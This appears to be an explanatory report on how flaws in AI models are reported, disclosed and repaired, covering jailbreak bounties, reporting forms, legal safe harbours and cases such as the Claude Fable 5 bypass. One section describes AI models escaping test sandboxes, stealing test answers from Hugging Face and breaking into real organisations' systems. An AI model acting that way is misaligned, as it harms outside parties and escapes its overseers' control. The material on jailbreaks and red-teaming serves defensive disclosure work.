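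Secrecy matters more because the company running the contest also judges the results. Anthropic decides at its sole discretion whether a jailbreak reveals enough to earn a reward. When an outside researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some outputs came from another source and that the rest contained only public information, as Kovacs reported for SecurityWeek. The company may well have been right, but outsiders could not check without seeing the dangerous text.

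The research organisation FAR.AI independently tested four models under the same conditions, which lets readers compare the companies in a way that the companies' own contests don't. It measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it reported that breaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, but that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test.

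The pay is also low for the work involved. Anthropic's first test paid about $20 per estimated hour, and the public demonstration paid about $15, with nearly all participants getting nothing. A prize for only the first person to succeed is especially risky for researchers, who may spend weeks on a method and lose to someone who finishes a day earlier. OpenAI's top reward for a security flaw is more than three times its reward for a universal biology jailbreak. Higher rewards would make it more convincing when nobody breaks the safeguards, because more experts would have had a reason to try. A criminal or a government might still pay more, though many researchers would never sell to either.

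### New methods for known dangers

These contests start with a danger the company has already identified. Anthropic knew it did not want Claude to help with chemical weapons, so it wrote questions about them and paid people to get Claude to answer them. The contest would not have paid a participant for noticing that Claude was unusually useful for defrauding pensioners.

Participants can still find methods the company did not expect. Anthropic's testers found the weakness that led to the exchange classifier and the programming error that let text through after the classifier had flagged it. Cunningham and colleagues concluded from such errors that companies must test the whole system, since a perfect classifier is useless if the software around it fails.

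Finding a new kind of misuse requires a different kind of search. The group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets, which no question about biology would have revealed. If Anthropic had added a question about rocket guidance, a participant might have shown that Claude would answer it, but the company would still have needed its own records to discover that somebody was building a rocket.

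## How reports reach the right people, and what protects those who make them

Suppose a doctoral student who studies bank fraud finds a wording that gets chatbots from three companies to write convincing scam messages. She wants all three companies to know about the jailbreak before fraudsters discover it, and she doesn't want a reward for reporting it. She also wants to keep her accounts, because the rest of her thesis depends on them.

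### Where to send the report

Someone reporting a flaw first has to find the right address. Anthropic's public security programme covers only infrastructure and code, so the company asks people to email jailbreaks to an address for model bugs. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* gives a different address for the same kind of report. OpenAI has two public bounties, plus one form for model behaviour and another for harmful content.

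More experienced people also struggle to find where to report flaws. While preparing FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers did not know about the reporting channels at OpenAI and Anthropic, and even fewer had heard of coordinators. Several times, researchers who had found a flaw that affected more than one developer asked the team where to report it. Often they had to use several systems with different forms.

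The team compared 12 reporting systems, mostly as they stood in the second half of 2025. The table shows six of them. MITRE ATLAS is the non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

| Recipient | Systems covered | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (security bounty) | Its own | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic (security form) | Its own | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
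| Google (AI programme) | Its own | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Any | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| CERT Coordination Center | Any | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | Any | 15 | 53 | No |

Of the 12 systems, three allow anonymous reports, nine offer a way to make a flaw public, and eight have some process for coordinating with other organisations. If the student filled in only the required fields on OpenAI's content form, CERT's form and MITRE's, she would give between 34 and 37 answers, many of them repeated.

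Recipients have good reasons to want detail, but even a long form can omit the facts they need most. Claude, for example, runs on Anthropic's website, through a programming interface and inside other companies' products, and a flaw may appear in only one of these. To reproduce it, Anthropic needs to know which version of the model the person used and how they reached it, but most forms collect only the model's name. Only CERT and Google ask whether the flaw is already public, which affects how urgently the recipient needs to act.

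### How FLARE-AI sorts and sends a report

FLARE-AI lets people write one report and send it to many recipients. They first answer three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. If it involves such images, the ordinary process stops, because sending the evidence may be a crime.

The other two answers determine which of four types the report is. The scam jailbreak has not hurt anyone yet, but a malicious person could use it, so it is a vulnerability. A flaw that has caused no harm and has no obvious malicious use is a hazard. The remaining two types are incidents and security incidents.

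The student then sees only the questions that apply to her type of report. Six fields are required, and she can fill in up to 30 if she has the details. Once she selects the three chatbots, the form shows links to the companies' usage policies so she can find the rule that the scam messages break.

FLARE-AI turns the student's answers into a file that other software can read. The file lists the affected products in a fixed format, so FLARE-AI can suggest recipients automatically. It would suggest the three developers and a coordinator that handles vulnerabilities, plus incident databases if the flaw had already caused harm. The student chooses from the list, and FLARE-AI sends the report by email or through a direct connection to the recipient's system. She can also download the file and send it herself.

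The system keeps no central copy of her report. In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Cohen and Sherrets support a central hub that would collect and analyse flaws as well as pass them on. A hub could reveal patterns across many reports, but it would also give attackers a store of unfixed flaws to steal.

Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads people to report more flaws. Longpre and colleagues leave its effects on reporting rates, triage and coordination to future work. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and some security researchers tested early versions by reporting flaws they had already found. These tests led to improvements in the form, such as an "unknown" option for some questions. But the participants were already willing to report a flaw, so the tests cannot show whether the form would lead to reports from people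 who would otherwise post a jailbreak on social media or do nothing.

FLARE-AI accepts reports of every type of flaw, but its recipients accept only some types. A company that excludes jailbreaks can still turn down the student's report, even if it is well presented.

### The legal risks of testing

The student probably had to break all three companies' rules to find out that her wording worked on their chatbots. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of service for the most popular AI systems prohibited jailbreaks and other ways around safeguards. Companies write these terms to deter criminals, but the terms also apply to someone who studies crime. A company could close her accounts without giving a reason, or even sue her.

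OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney have reportedly suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures. It gave no refunds, so the cost of this kind of research can soon reach hundreds of dollars, and blocks on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to start again.

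It is unclear how many people these risks deter. Longpre and co-authors relied on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, and they acknowledge that this sample leaves out anyone who decided against such research. They also say that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. The artist, Reid Southen, is a co-author, and the whole group would benefit from easier access.

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation or beyond what it has authorised, and some violations are also crimes. It is uncertain how the law applies to a strange request typed into a public chatbot. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. But the student was studying fraud, not computer security. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer,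 warned that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

Copyright law is now less of a threat. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits getting around technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. In 2024 the US government refused to exempt AI research from this section, partly because the Copyright Office thought common testing methods did not violate it. These methods include using jailbreaks and opening a new account after a ban, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. The student's tests would probably be safe under Section 1201, but she could still face a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or the companies' terms.

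The law is much stricter about sexual images of children, where even possession can be a crime and the reason for having them may not matter. Someone who tests whether an image generator will produce such images could break the law if it does, and again by attaching the image to a report. In the FLARE-AI survey, Longpre and colleagues credited only the AI Incident Database with guidance on this, although Google has a separate route for reporting illegal content.

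FLARE-AI blocks these reports and directs people to specialist authorities. Child-safety experts suggested to the team that people could also file a second report naming the model and the risk, without pictures, prompts or a detailed description. The developer could then learn about the flaw without anyone sending it illegal material.

### What a safe harbour promises

In their 2024 proposal, Longpre and colleagues ask companies for two promises. One is a legal safe harbour, under which a company would not sue people who do good-faith research within its published rules. It would treat their testing as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and set aside any terms of service that forbid it. If somebody else sued, the company would make it known that the research was done in good faith.

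Under a technical safe harbour, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. It would also offer a transparent appeals process and restore any account it had wrongly suspended. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid other people's data, and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

The proposal matters most to a researcher whose findings embarrass the company. Longpre and colleagues therefore insist that the company should not be the only judge of good faith. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision for themselves. In June 2026 Anthropic still kept "final and sole discretion" over this in its public security programme, though it generally presumes good faith in people who follow its rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* also requires researchers to comply with all applicable laws,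 but it is hard for them to be sure they are complying when it is unclear how those laws apply to AI.

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that in 2024 none of the seven developers in the study offered comprehensive protection. OpenAI had already extended its safe harbour to some research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal. In its 2024 bounty rules, OpenAI promised this protection to people who followed its policy when studying problems with a model's behaviour.

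In January 2026 HackerOne introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* exempts good-faith research on its own AI systems from conflicting terms of service and promises not to take legal action over it. Under HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, the company cannot decide alone what counts as good faith or withdraw the protection afterwards.

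New HackerOne programmes get the older safe harbour for security research by default, but companies must choose to add the AI version. Adopting it does not change a programme's scope, so a company could promise not to sue the student and still refuse to consider her jailbreak.

A safe harbour also binds only the company that offers it. GitHub, which hosts software code, warns researchers that its own "cannot bind any third party". The student tested three companies' chatbots, so she needs a safe harbour from each.

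### Misusers who claim to be researchers

If companies stop closing the accounts of people who ask for scam messages, fraudsters may start calling themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the legal promise depends on what people do, not on who they say they are. The student told the companies about the flaw and sent no scam messages. The promise would not protect a fraudster in court if he used the messages to rob pensioners.

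This reply is less convincing for the technical promise, because the company must decide what to do with an account before it knows what the user will do. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from someone fixing a program or someone planning to break into it. If someone asks for help with a biological weapon, reviewing the request afterwards may be too late, because the answer itself is dangerous.

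Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance. Each body would give its researchers traceable access and take responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, a company could keep its usual enforcement and let researchers appeal suspensions, ideally to an independent reviewer.

An appeal does little to help an impostor, because the account stays closed until someone has examined the evidence. An honest researcher may lose weeks of work in the meantime. Approval in advance avoids that delay but, like verified access, favours people backed by an institution. A quick and fair appeal is probably enough for research on scam messages, though it is hard to see how a company could avoid checking people first when the research involves dangerous biology.

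### How companies warn each other

If the student tells only one of the three companies, the other two may never hear about the flaw. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors. A company has little commercial reason to help a rival, and it may also owe the finder some privacy. GitHub, for example, tells researchers before sharing even non-identifying details of their reports with another affected company.

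The student could instead send her report to the CERT Coordination Center. Its staff would arrange a publication date with all three companies, by default 45 days after the report. The center has already handled jailbreaks this way. Its 2025 notice *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* described two methods that worked on chatbots from several developers.

Coordination is harder for AI than for ordinary software. A coordinator can normally announce that one version of a program has a flaw and the next does not. The public usually can't see when a company changes the model behind a chatbot, so if the student's wording fails one day, she may not know whether the company has fixed the flaw or she was unlucky.

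Large developers also have a private route. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI. Under the agreement, members can exchange details that would be dangerous to publish, such as a working jailbreak for questions about biology. But the agreement covers only member companies, so the student cannot use it herself, and outsiders cannot tell how often members do.

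### The disclosures of July 2026

In July 2026, one developer's public disclosure led another to discover problems of its own. These were failures during testing rather than misuse, because nobody was using the models to cause harm.

On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The company did not yet know which model was responsible, according to Willison (2026). Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had broken in during a test of their hacking skills. For the test, OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and run them without its usual classifiers.

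The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models escaped through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages. They then broke into Hugging Face's database to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker.

The announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the review began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests that day, and by 24 July it had identified three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. It notified the organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

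Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, had left the connection open. Claude mostly mistook the real systems for part of the exercise, though one model continued its attack after recognising that its target was real. Another model published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

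The earliest incidents dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's records for about three months. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the break-in. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't pursue the goals its developer intended.

OpenAI's models exploited a flaw in Artifactory, while Anthropic's Claude used a connection that should have been closed. A warning about Artifactory alone would have given Anthropic little reason to find its own mistake. OpenAI's description of the whole event was more useful because Anthropic could then look for tests in which a model had reached the real internet.

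This is an argument for sharing accounts of what went wrong as well as instructions for reproducing a flaw. But it is only one very public case, and competitors can ignore a student's email about scam messages much more easily than a break-in by a leading company's AI.

### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the main laws on advanced AI require developers to report serious incidents to governments. A duty to accept flaw reports is different because it would require a company to receive the student's warning even before anyone lost money.

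The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Those that sign its safety and security chapter agree to monitor their models after release. The code lists anonymous reporting channels and bug bounties as examples of how to do this. Signatories must consider these examples but don't have to adopt every one. Enterprise Security Tech reported that HackerOne, which earns money from bounties, welcomed the support for bounties and third-party reporting channels in the code's final draft.

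The code also includes a limited safe harbour. Signatories agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their models and not to retaliate, legally or technically, when these evaluators test the models or publish findings. The evaluators must follow conditions on privacy, public safety and disclosure. Companies select the evaluators from applicants, so the student could not assume she was covered.

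Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Members of the public can also report these incidents to the office. The narrow definition covers catastrophic harm, deaths or injuries that result from a developer losing control of a model or an intruder gaining access to its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and some cases where a model deceives its developer. The student could not use this channel to report a jailbreak that gets a model to write scam messages.

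New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Neither state's law requires a developer to run a bounty or to accept flaw reports from the public.

Incident-reporting requirements can also exclude failures during testing. In July 2026 two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the Hugging Face break-in as an example of the danger. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require reports only of certain severe events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". It would therefore probably not require a report of the break-in its sponsors cited.

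Some laws require organisations to accept flaw reports, but they were written for computer security. Longpre and colleagues note that US civilian agencies and federal IT contractors must have disclosure policies, and that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to have a process for coordinated disclosure. That Act takes full effect in December 2027. A flaw that exposed the chatbot's customer records would fit these rules much better than the student's jailbreak, which exposes nobody's data and leaves the software working as usual.

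## Whether reported flaws get fixed

Suppose the student's warning about the scam messages reaches all three companies, and each agrees that the jailbreak is real. Their engineers then have to stop the models from helping fraudsters without preventing banks from using the models to write payment reminders.

### Why models are hard to patch

An engineer can usually trace a flaw in ordinary software to particular lines of code. If customers of an online shop can open each other's invoices by changing a number in the web address, the engineer adds a check that the invoice belongs to the person requesting it. The check works the same way every time. A tester can then confirm that changing the number no longer works and that customers can still open their own invoices.

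A language model produces each word through a calculation over billions of parameters, and the parameters that help it write a fake reminder for a scam also help it write a real reminder. Engineers therefore can't remove the flaw by deleting a line of code. They can train the model to behave differently or build safeguards around it.

More training also changes parameters that the model uses for other tasks. If the new examples teach it to refuse messages about overdue payments, it may start refusing landlords and debt charities. The company then has to retest the whole model, not only its handling of scams. An update intended as an improvement can introduce a new fault, as happened when OpenAI's update to GPT-4o made it flatter users.

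Because a model's answers vary, it is also hard to tell whether a repair has worked. Suppose the student's wording used to succeed one time in three. If it now fails 20 times in a row, something has almost certainly changed, because an unrepaired model would produce such a run only about 0.03% of the time. But if the wording used to succeed one time in a hundred, an unrepaired model would produce such a run about 82% of the time.

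Even a real improvement may block only the jailbreak as the student worded it. The engineer should also try paraphrases, translations and requests split over several messages, but nobody can try them all. Most fixes therefore lower a jailbreak's success rate without bringing it to zero, and the company has to decide what rate is low enough to close the report.

*Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) argues that the process for disclosing software vulnerabilities needs adapting for AI. It proposed the definition of a flaw that the organisers at DEF CON later used. Under that definition, a company can close a report by changing either the model's behaviour or its stated scope. Changing the scope is easier, but it doesn't stop anyone from using the model for fraud.

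Unlike most software makers, a company that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every user at once, without waiting for anyone to install an update. A developer that releases a model's weights for download cannot do this, because people can keep using the old copy, and attackers have a strong reason to do so.

### The available repairs

Companies have four main ways to deal with a jailbreak like the student's.

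| Repair | How it would work on the scam messages | Main costs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The model learns to refuse them | Training and a full round of tests, with possible changes to unrelated behaviour | Wordings unlike the training examples |
| A new classifier | A separate model blocks the request or the answer | Extra computing and false alarms | Disguised requests |
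| Account action | Staff restrict or ban people who send them | Staff time, monitoring of conversations and some wrongful bans | New accounts and other companies' models |
| Removing a feature | The product stops writing demands for payment | Every honest user loses the feature | Other features that can do the same job |

A company can also return to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but this helps only if the earlier version lacked the flaw.

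A classifier is often the most practical fix because it leaves the main model unchanged, and the company can adjust or remove it if it causes trouble, usually through false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people ask a chatbot for 10 million business messages a day and that 1,000 of those requests come from fraudsters. A classifier that catches 99% of the fraudulent requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the honest ones would block 990 fraudulent requests and about 50,000 honest ones, or roughly 50 honest requests for every fraudulent one.

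Removing a feature works only if the company blocks every way of using it. After xAI announced that it had blocked Grok from undressing people in photographs, Reuters could still get such pictures from it.

Companies don't spend the same effort on every danger. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that developers have hardened their models against a subset of harmful requests. FAR.AI's testers can get a model to answer some other requests in only about ten minutes. The time also varies by company, so breaking one developer's latest model might take half an hour and another's five hours. It makes sense to guard against biological misuse first, but the student's scam messages probably get less attention.

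### Claude Fable 5: from launch to suspension

The fastest well-documented repair of a reported jailbreak came after the US government intervened. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic gave it the strongest safeguards it had ever used and doubled the number of staff working on them in the month before launch.

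The company deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers should unlock the harmless requests in this margin but not the dangerous ones.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners, found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities despite the classifiers. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Their report came to the government's attention, and on Friday 12 June the Commerce Department put both models under export controls.

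*American Government Takes Down Claude Fable* (Mowshowitz, 2026) described the order the next day. The order came in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and prohibited access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. It took effect at once. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it suspended both models for everybody, although the bypass affected one kind of task.

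### Disagreement about the danger

According to CyberScoop, the administration reasoned that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. Anthropic replied that an adversary would gain almost nothing by doing so. It tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and many weaker ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify them. Every model it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit demonstration.

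Anthropic privately sent the research to Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security and a former government adviser on cybersecurity, and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders. Fortune (2026) reported that she found the technique easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk.

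Defenders routinely ask a model to find the bugs in a file, repair them, explain why the repair matters and write tests to confirm that it works. Finding the bugs gives an attacker the same information. Moussouris argued, in a passage that Willison quoted, that the researchers' prompts worked "because they were defensive requests", and that Anthropic could not remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. Willison worried that officials who had heard for months about AI "cyber attacks" might ban any model that could help people secure their code.

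The method was simple, so the administration was probably right that others could find it. But that matters less if what the method gives access to is already widely available. Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that it is, but covers only the vulnerabilities that the Amazon researchers happened to find. A fuller test would have used the same method on harder code, where weaker models fail and Fable 5 might not. Anthropic maintains that the method gave access only to routine defensive work.

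The public could hardly check any of this at the time. Anthropic was losing business every day the suspension lasted, and it had chosen which outside expert to consult. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper.

Anthropic later proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria, in a draft it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. Breadth is the number of different tasks the jailbreak works for. Ease of weaponization depends on how much effort an attack would take, and discoverability depends on how easily someone could learn the technique.

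On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low for capability gain. It would score higher for discoverability, especially after newspapers described it. The administration focused mostly on how easily an adversary could obtain the technique, while Anthropic and Moussouris focused on what the adversary could do with it. A shared scale would have made this disagreement easier to see, though it would not have settled how much weight each factor deserved.

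### The repair and its price

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension.

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. If exactly 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, someone would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts. Anthropic expects answers that get through to lack the detail an attacker needs, and its other safeguards look for patterns of misuse. The 99% figure applies only to the reported technique, so it doesn't estimate how often the classifier would stop a new variation.

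The repair also affects programmers with harmless requests. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that Anthropic admitted the classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. When this happens, the product notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic did not say how many requests this affects.

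Opus 4.8 was also one of the models that could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. A person who tries the old technique on Fable 5 may therefore end up with a model that can do the same job, unless that model's own safeguards block the request. If Anthropic was right about the danger, the fix prevented very little harm. It could still be useful if a similar technique would have exposed abilities that only Fable 5 has.

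Anthropic says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The center belongs to the Commerce Department, which had imposed the export controls. By this account, the center thought highly of safeguards that another part of the department had considered inadequate less than three weeks earlier.

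Moussouris was partly right. Anthropic blocked the technique, but doing so caused some harm to the people she wanted to protect. In arguing against the export controls, she also made a much stronger claim, that models with built-in limits are more dangerous than models with no guardrails. She pointed out that attackers can turn to foreign models or ones with downloadable weights. To support the stronger claim, someone would have to show that Fable 5's safeguards hinder defenders more than attackers, and neither side has published that comparison.

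Anthropic repaired a narrow jailbreak of Fable 5 in under three weeks when its main product was off the market, but few reports put a company under that much pressure. It has since opened a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and announced a team to watch its most important reporting channels around the clock. It promises to start work on temporary protections as soon as it confirms one of the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that criminals are using to attack power grids or banks. The announcement sets no deadline for less severe jailbreaks.

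### A jailbreak that Anthropic had marked as resolved

The jailbreak known as Inception was handled much more slowly. David Kuszmar reported it to the CERT Coordination Center, which notified Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Mistral and DeepSeek on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. The center published its notice on 25 April, so the first five companies had 50 days to respond before publication and X had 17.

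In its notice, the CERT Coordination Center considered Inception and a second jailbreak low-severity on their own. It was more concerned that almost the same wording worked on so many companies' systems. It reported that various companies had provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreaks.

The notice does not make clear which companies those were. It lists seven companies but includes a statement from only one, DeepSeek, which called Inception a traditional jailbreak rather than an "architectural-level vulnerability" and promised to keep improving its protections. The notice gives DeepSeek's status as "Not Affected", although it also names DeepSeek among the services on which Inception worked. Someone choosing a chatbot could not tell from the notice which companies had fixed which flaws.

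Kuszmar (2026) described several such methods in *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, published that July in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. He called for companies to deploy models more slowly and be more open about them. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), he had worked with CERT staff and found seven jailbreaks, two of which worked on Claude. Anthropic had marked both as resolved.

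A few days before Anthropic's stock-market debut in November 2026, Kuszmar tried Inception again. He says the same prompts still worked on Claude, about 20 months after CERT had notified Anthropic, and that the company did not answer his emails.

This is one researcher's account of his own test. If it is accurate, there are several possible explanations. Anthropic may never have fixed the flaw, and "resolved" may have meant only that somebody had closed the report. Anthropic may have fixed the models it had at the time, but a later model may have lost the protection, since the company released many new versions in those 20 months. Or the fix may block most attempts, and Kuszmar's may have been an exception.

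Software companies use regression tests to check that old bugs have not returned. An AI company could similarly keep every jailbreak it has accepted and run each one many times on every new model before release. Kuszmar complained that even the most basic blacklist would have stopped his prompts. A list of exact prompts is poor protection against criminals, who can change a few words, but a company should at least be able to stop the version it has already received.

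The difference in speed between the responses to Inception and the Fable 5 bypass had more to do with who was demanding a repair than with how dangerous each flaw was. CERT's low rating may explain why Inception was not treated as urgent, but Anthropic also regarded the Fable 5 bypass as minor and repaired it in less than three weeks.

### Other evidence on repairs

Like Inception, another jailbreak kept working after it was discovered. In 2025, researchers at Ben-Gurion University tested leading chatbots with a technique that had been public for more than seven months, and it still worked on many of them, according to Futurism. Abdullahi (2025) reported in *AI Chatbot Jailbreaking Security Threat is 'Immediate, Tangible, and Deeply Concerning'* that the same research drew attention to how slowly companies were responding. Companies could already read about the technique, so a better reporting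 channel would not have solved this problem.

Tests by 0DIN, which runs a bounty for flaws in AI models, also show signs of progress. 0DIN keeps a catalogue of jailbreaks and tries them on new releases. It found 130 that worked on Claude Opus 4.7 and 91 that worked on Opus 4.8, a 30% fall. It found 11 that worked on Fable 5, but that figure is not comparable because the suspension interrupted the testing, and 0DIN expected it to rise.

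Even the first two figures don't show how many repairs resulted from reports. Anthropic may have made its models more resistant in general, which would defeat some old jailbreaks whether or not anybody had reported them. The cause of a repair makes no difference to users, but it matters to the argument for flaw reporting. One could measure this directly by following a set of reports from arrival to repair, then retesting the repairs on later models.

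Google says about one in six reports led to protective measures, which is the closest figure there is to a rate at which reported flaws get fixed. That share is hard to judge without knowing how many of the other reports were valid, and Google did not say whether the protections lasted.

### More reports than staff can check

A person usually has to read a report and decide whether the flaw is real before anyone can repair it. AI has made reports much easier to write but not equally easy to check. Hale (2026) reports in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* that GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private programme in July 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports. Google temporarily froze reports to its open-source programme that October.

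A flood of reports can reduce the number of flaws that get fixed, even if it includes more valid reports than before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team can triage 40 reports a week. It used to receive 40, of which 10 were valid, and it found all 10. AI tools then raise the total to 400, of which 20 are valid. If the team picks 40 of them at random, it will find two valid reports on average, and the other 18 will wait in the queue.

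A company can avoid picking at random by giving priority to people whose earlier reports were good. A private bounty does this by admitting only invited researchers. The student who studies bank fraud would have no record, so her first report could go to the back of the queue with the invented bugs. The people who know most about a particular kind of misuse will often have no record either.

GitHub and Google were dealing with reports about ordinary software. Reports about models are easier to handle in some ways and harder in others. A jailbreak report normally includes the prompt, so a company can test it automatically and discard the report if the prompt doesn't work. With a large program, an engineer may need hours to rule out a reported flaw that doesn't exist.

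Many of the jailbreaks that an AI tool produces could be real, but staff would have to decide which of them reveal separate weaknesses. One working prompt can yield hundreds of rewordings that also work, as the DEF CON panel found when it paid for single jailbreaks. Automatic testing also can't settle whether an answer is dangerous. A company might need a chemist or a fraud investigator to judge that, and few triage teams have either on call.

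### Finding flaws faster than fixing them

Valid reports can also pile up after triage. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of software flaws that AI has found. The security firm VulnCheck reviewed it and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The fixed flaws are about 4% of the total.

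The final share of reported flaws that get fixed will probably be higher, because maintainers need time to write and test repairs, and a fast-growing ledger will always contain many recent reports. Still, a maintainer who receives fifty valid reports in a month has to fix those flaws with the same staff or volunteer time as before.

Software that connects AI models to other systems has a similar backlog of unfixed flaws. The security firm Alt Security studied programs built around the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI assistants to outside tools and data. Matthews (2026) reported in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that companies had released fixes for all five vulnerabilities the firm had identified publicly, but that many of the dozens it had disclosed privately were still unfixed.

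The repair of a published flaw doesn't show that publicity got it fixed, because security researchers often wait for a repair before they publish. The Model Context Protocol cases show that one standard can lead to similar mistakes in many companies' products, and each company has to repair its own.

These backlogs concern ordinary code, and a model's developer is better equipped to fix flaws than most maintainers. It has money and specialist staff, it controls the system it needs to repair, and it can deploy a new classifier to all users in a day. One classifier can also stop many jailbreaks at once, including some that nobody has reported, whereas repairing the shop's invoice page fixes only that page.

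AI developers have a harder time than software maintainers knowing when a reported flaw is fixed. A maintainer can usually close a report once the bug is gone and the tests pass. With a model, each extra safeguard brings more false alarms, and the next version may undo an old repair. Developers therefore have to retest a growing number of reported jailbreaks on every new model they release.

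## Whether reporting reduces harm

Fixing a reported flaw prevents harm only if someone would otherwise have used it and cannot get the same result another way. Anthropic's block on the reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 may have prevented very little harm, because many weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities.

### What one report is worth

A simple formula gives the net benefit of a single report:

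Net benefit = *b* × *f* × *H* − *D* − *C*

*H* is the harm misusers would do with the flaw, and *b* is the chance that they would exploit it before it closed for some other reason. *f* is the share of that harm that the fix prevents once misusers have tried other routes. *D* is the harm disclosure causes, for example if a jailbreak leaks before the company has blocked it. *C* is the burden on legitimate users and staff.

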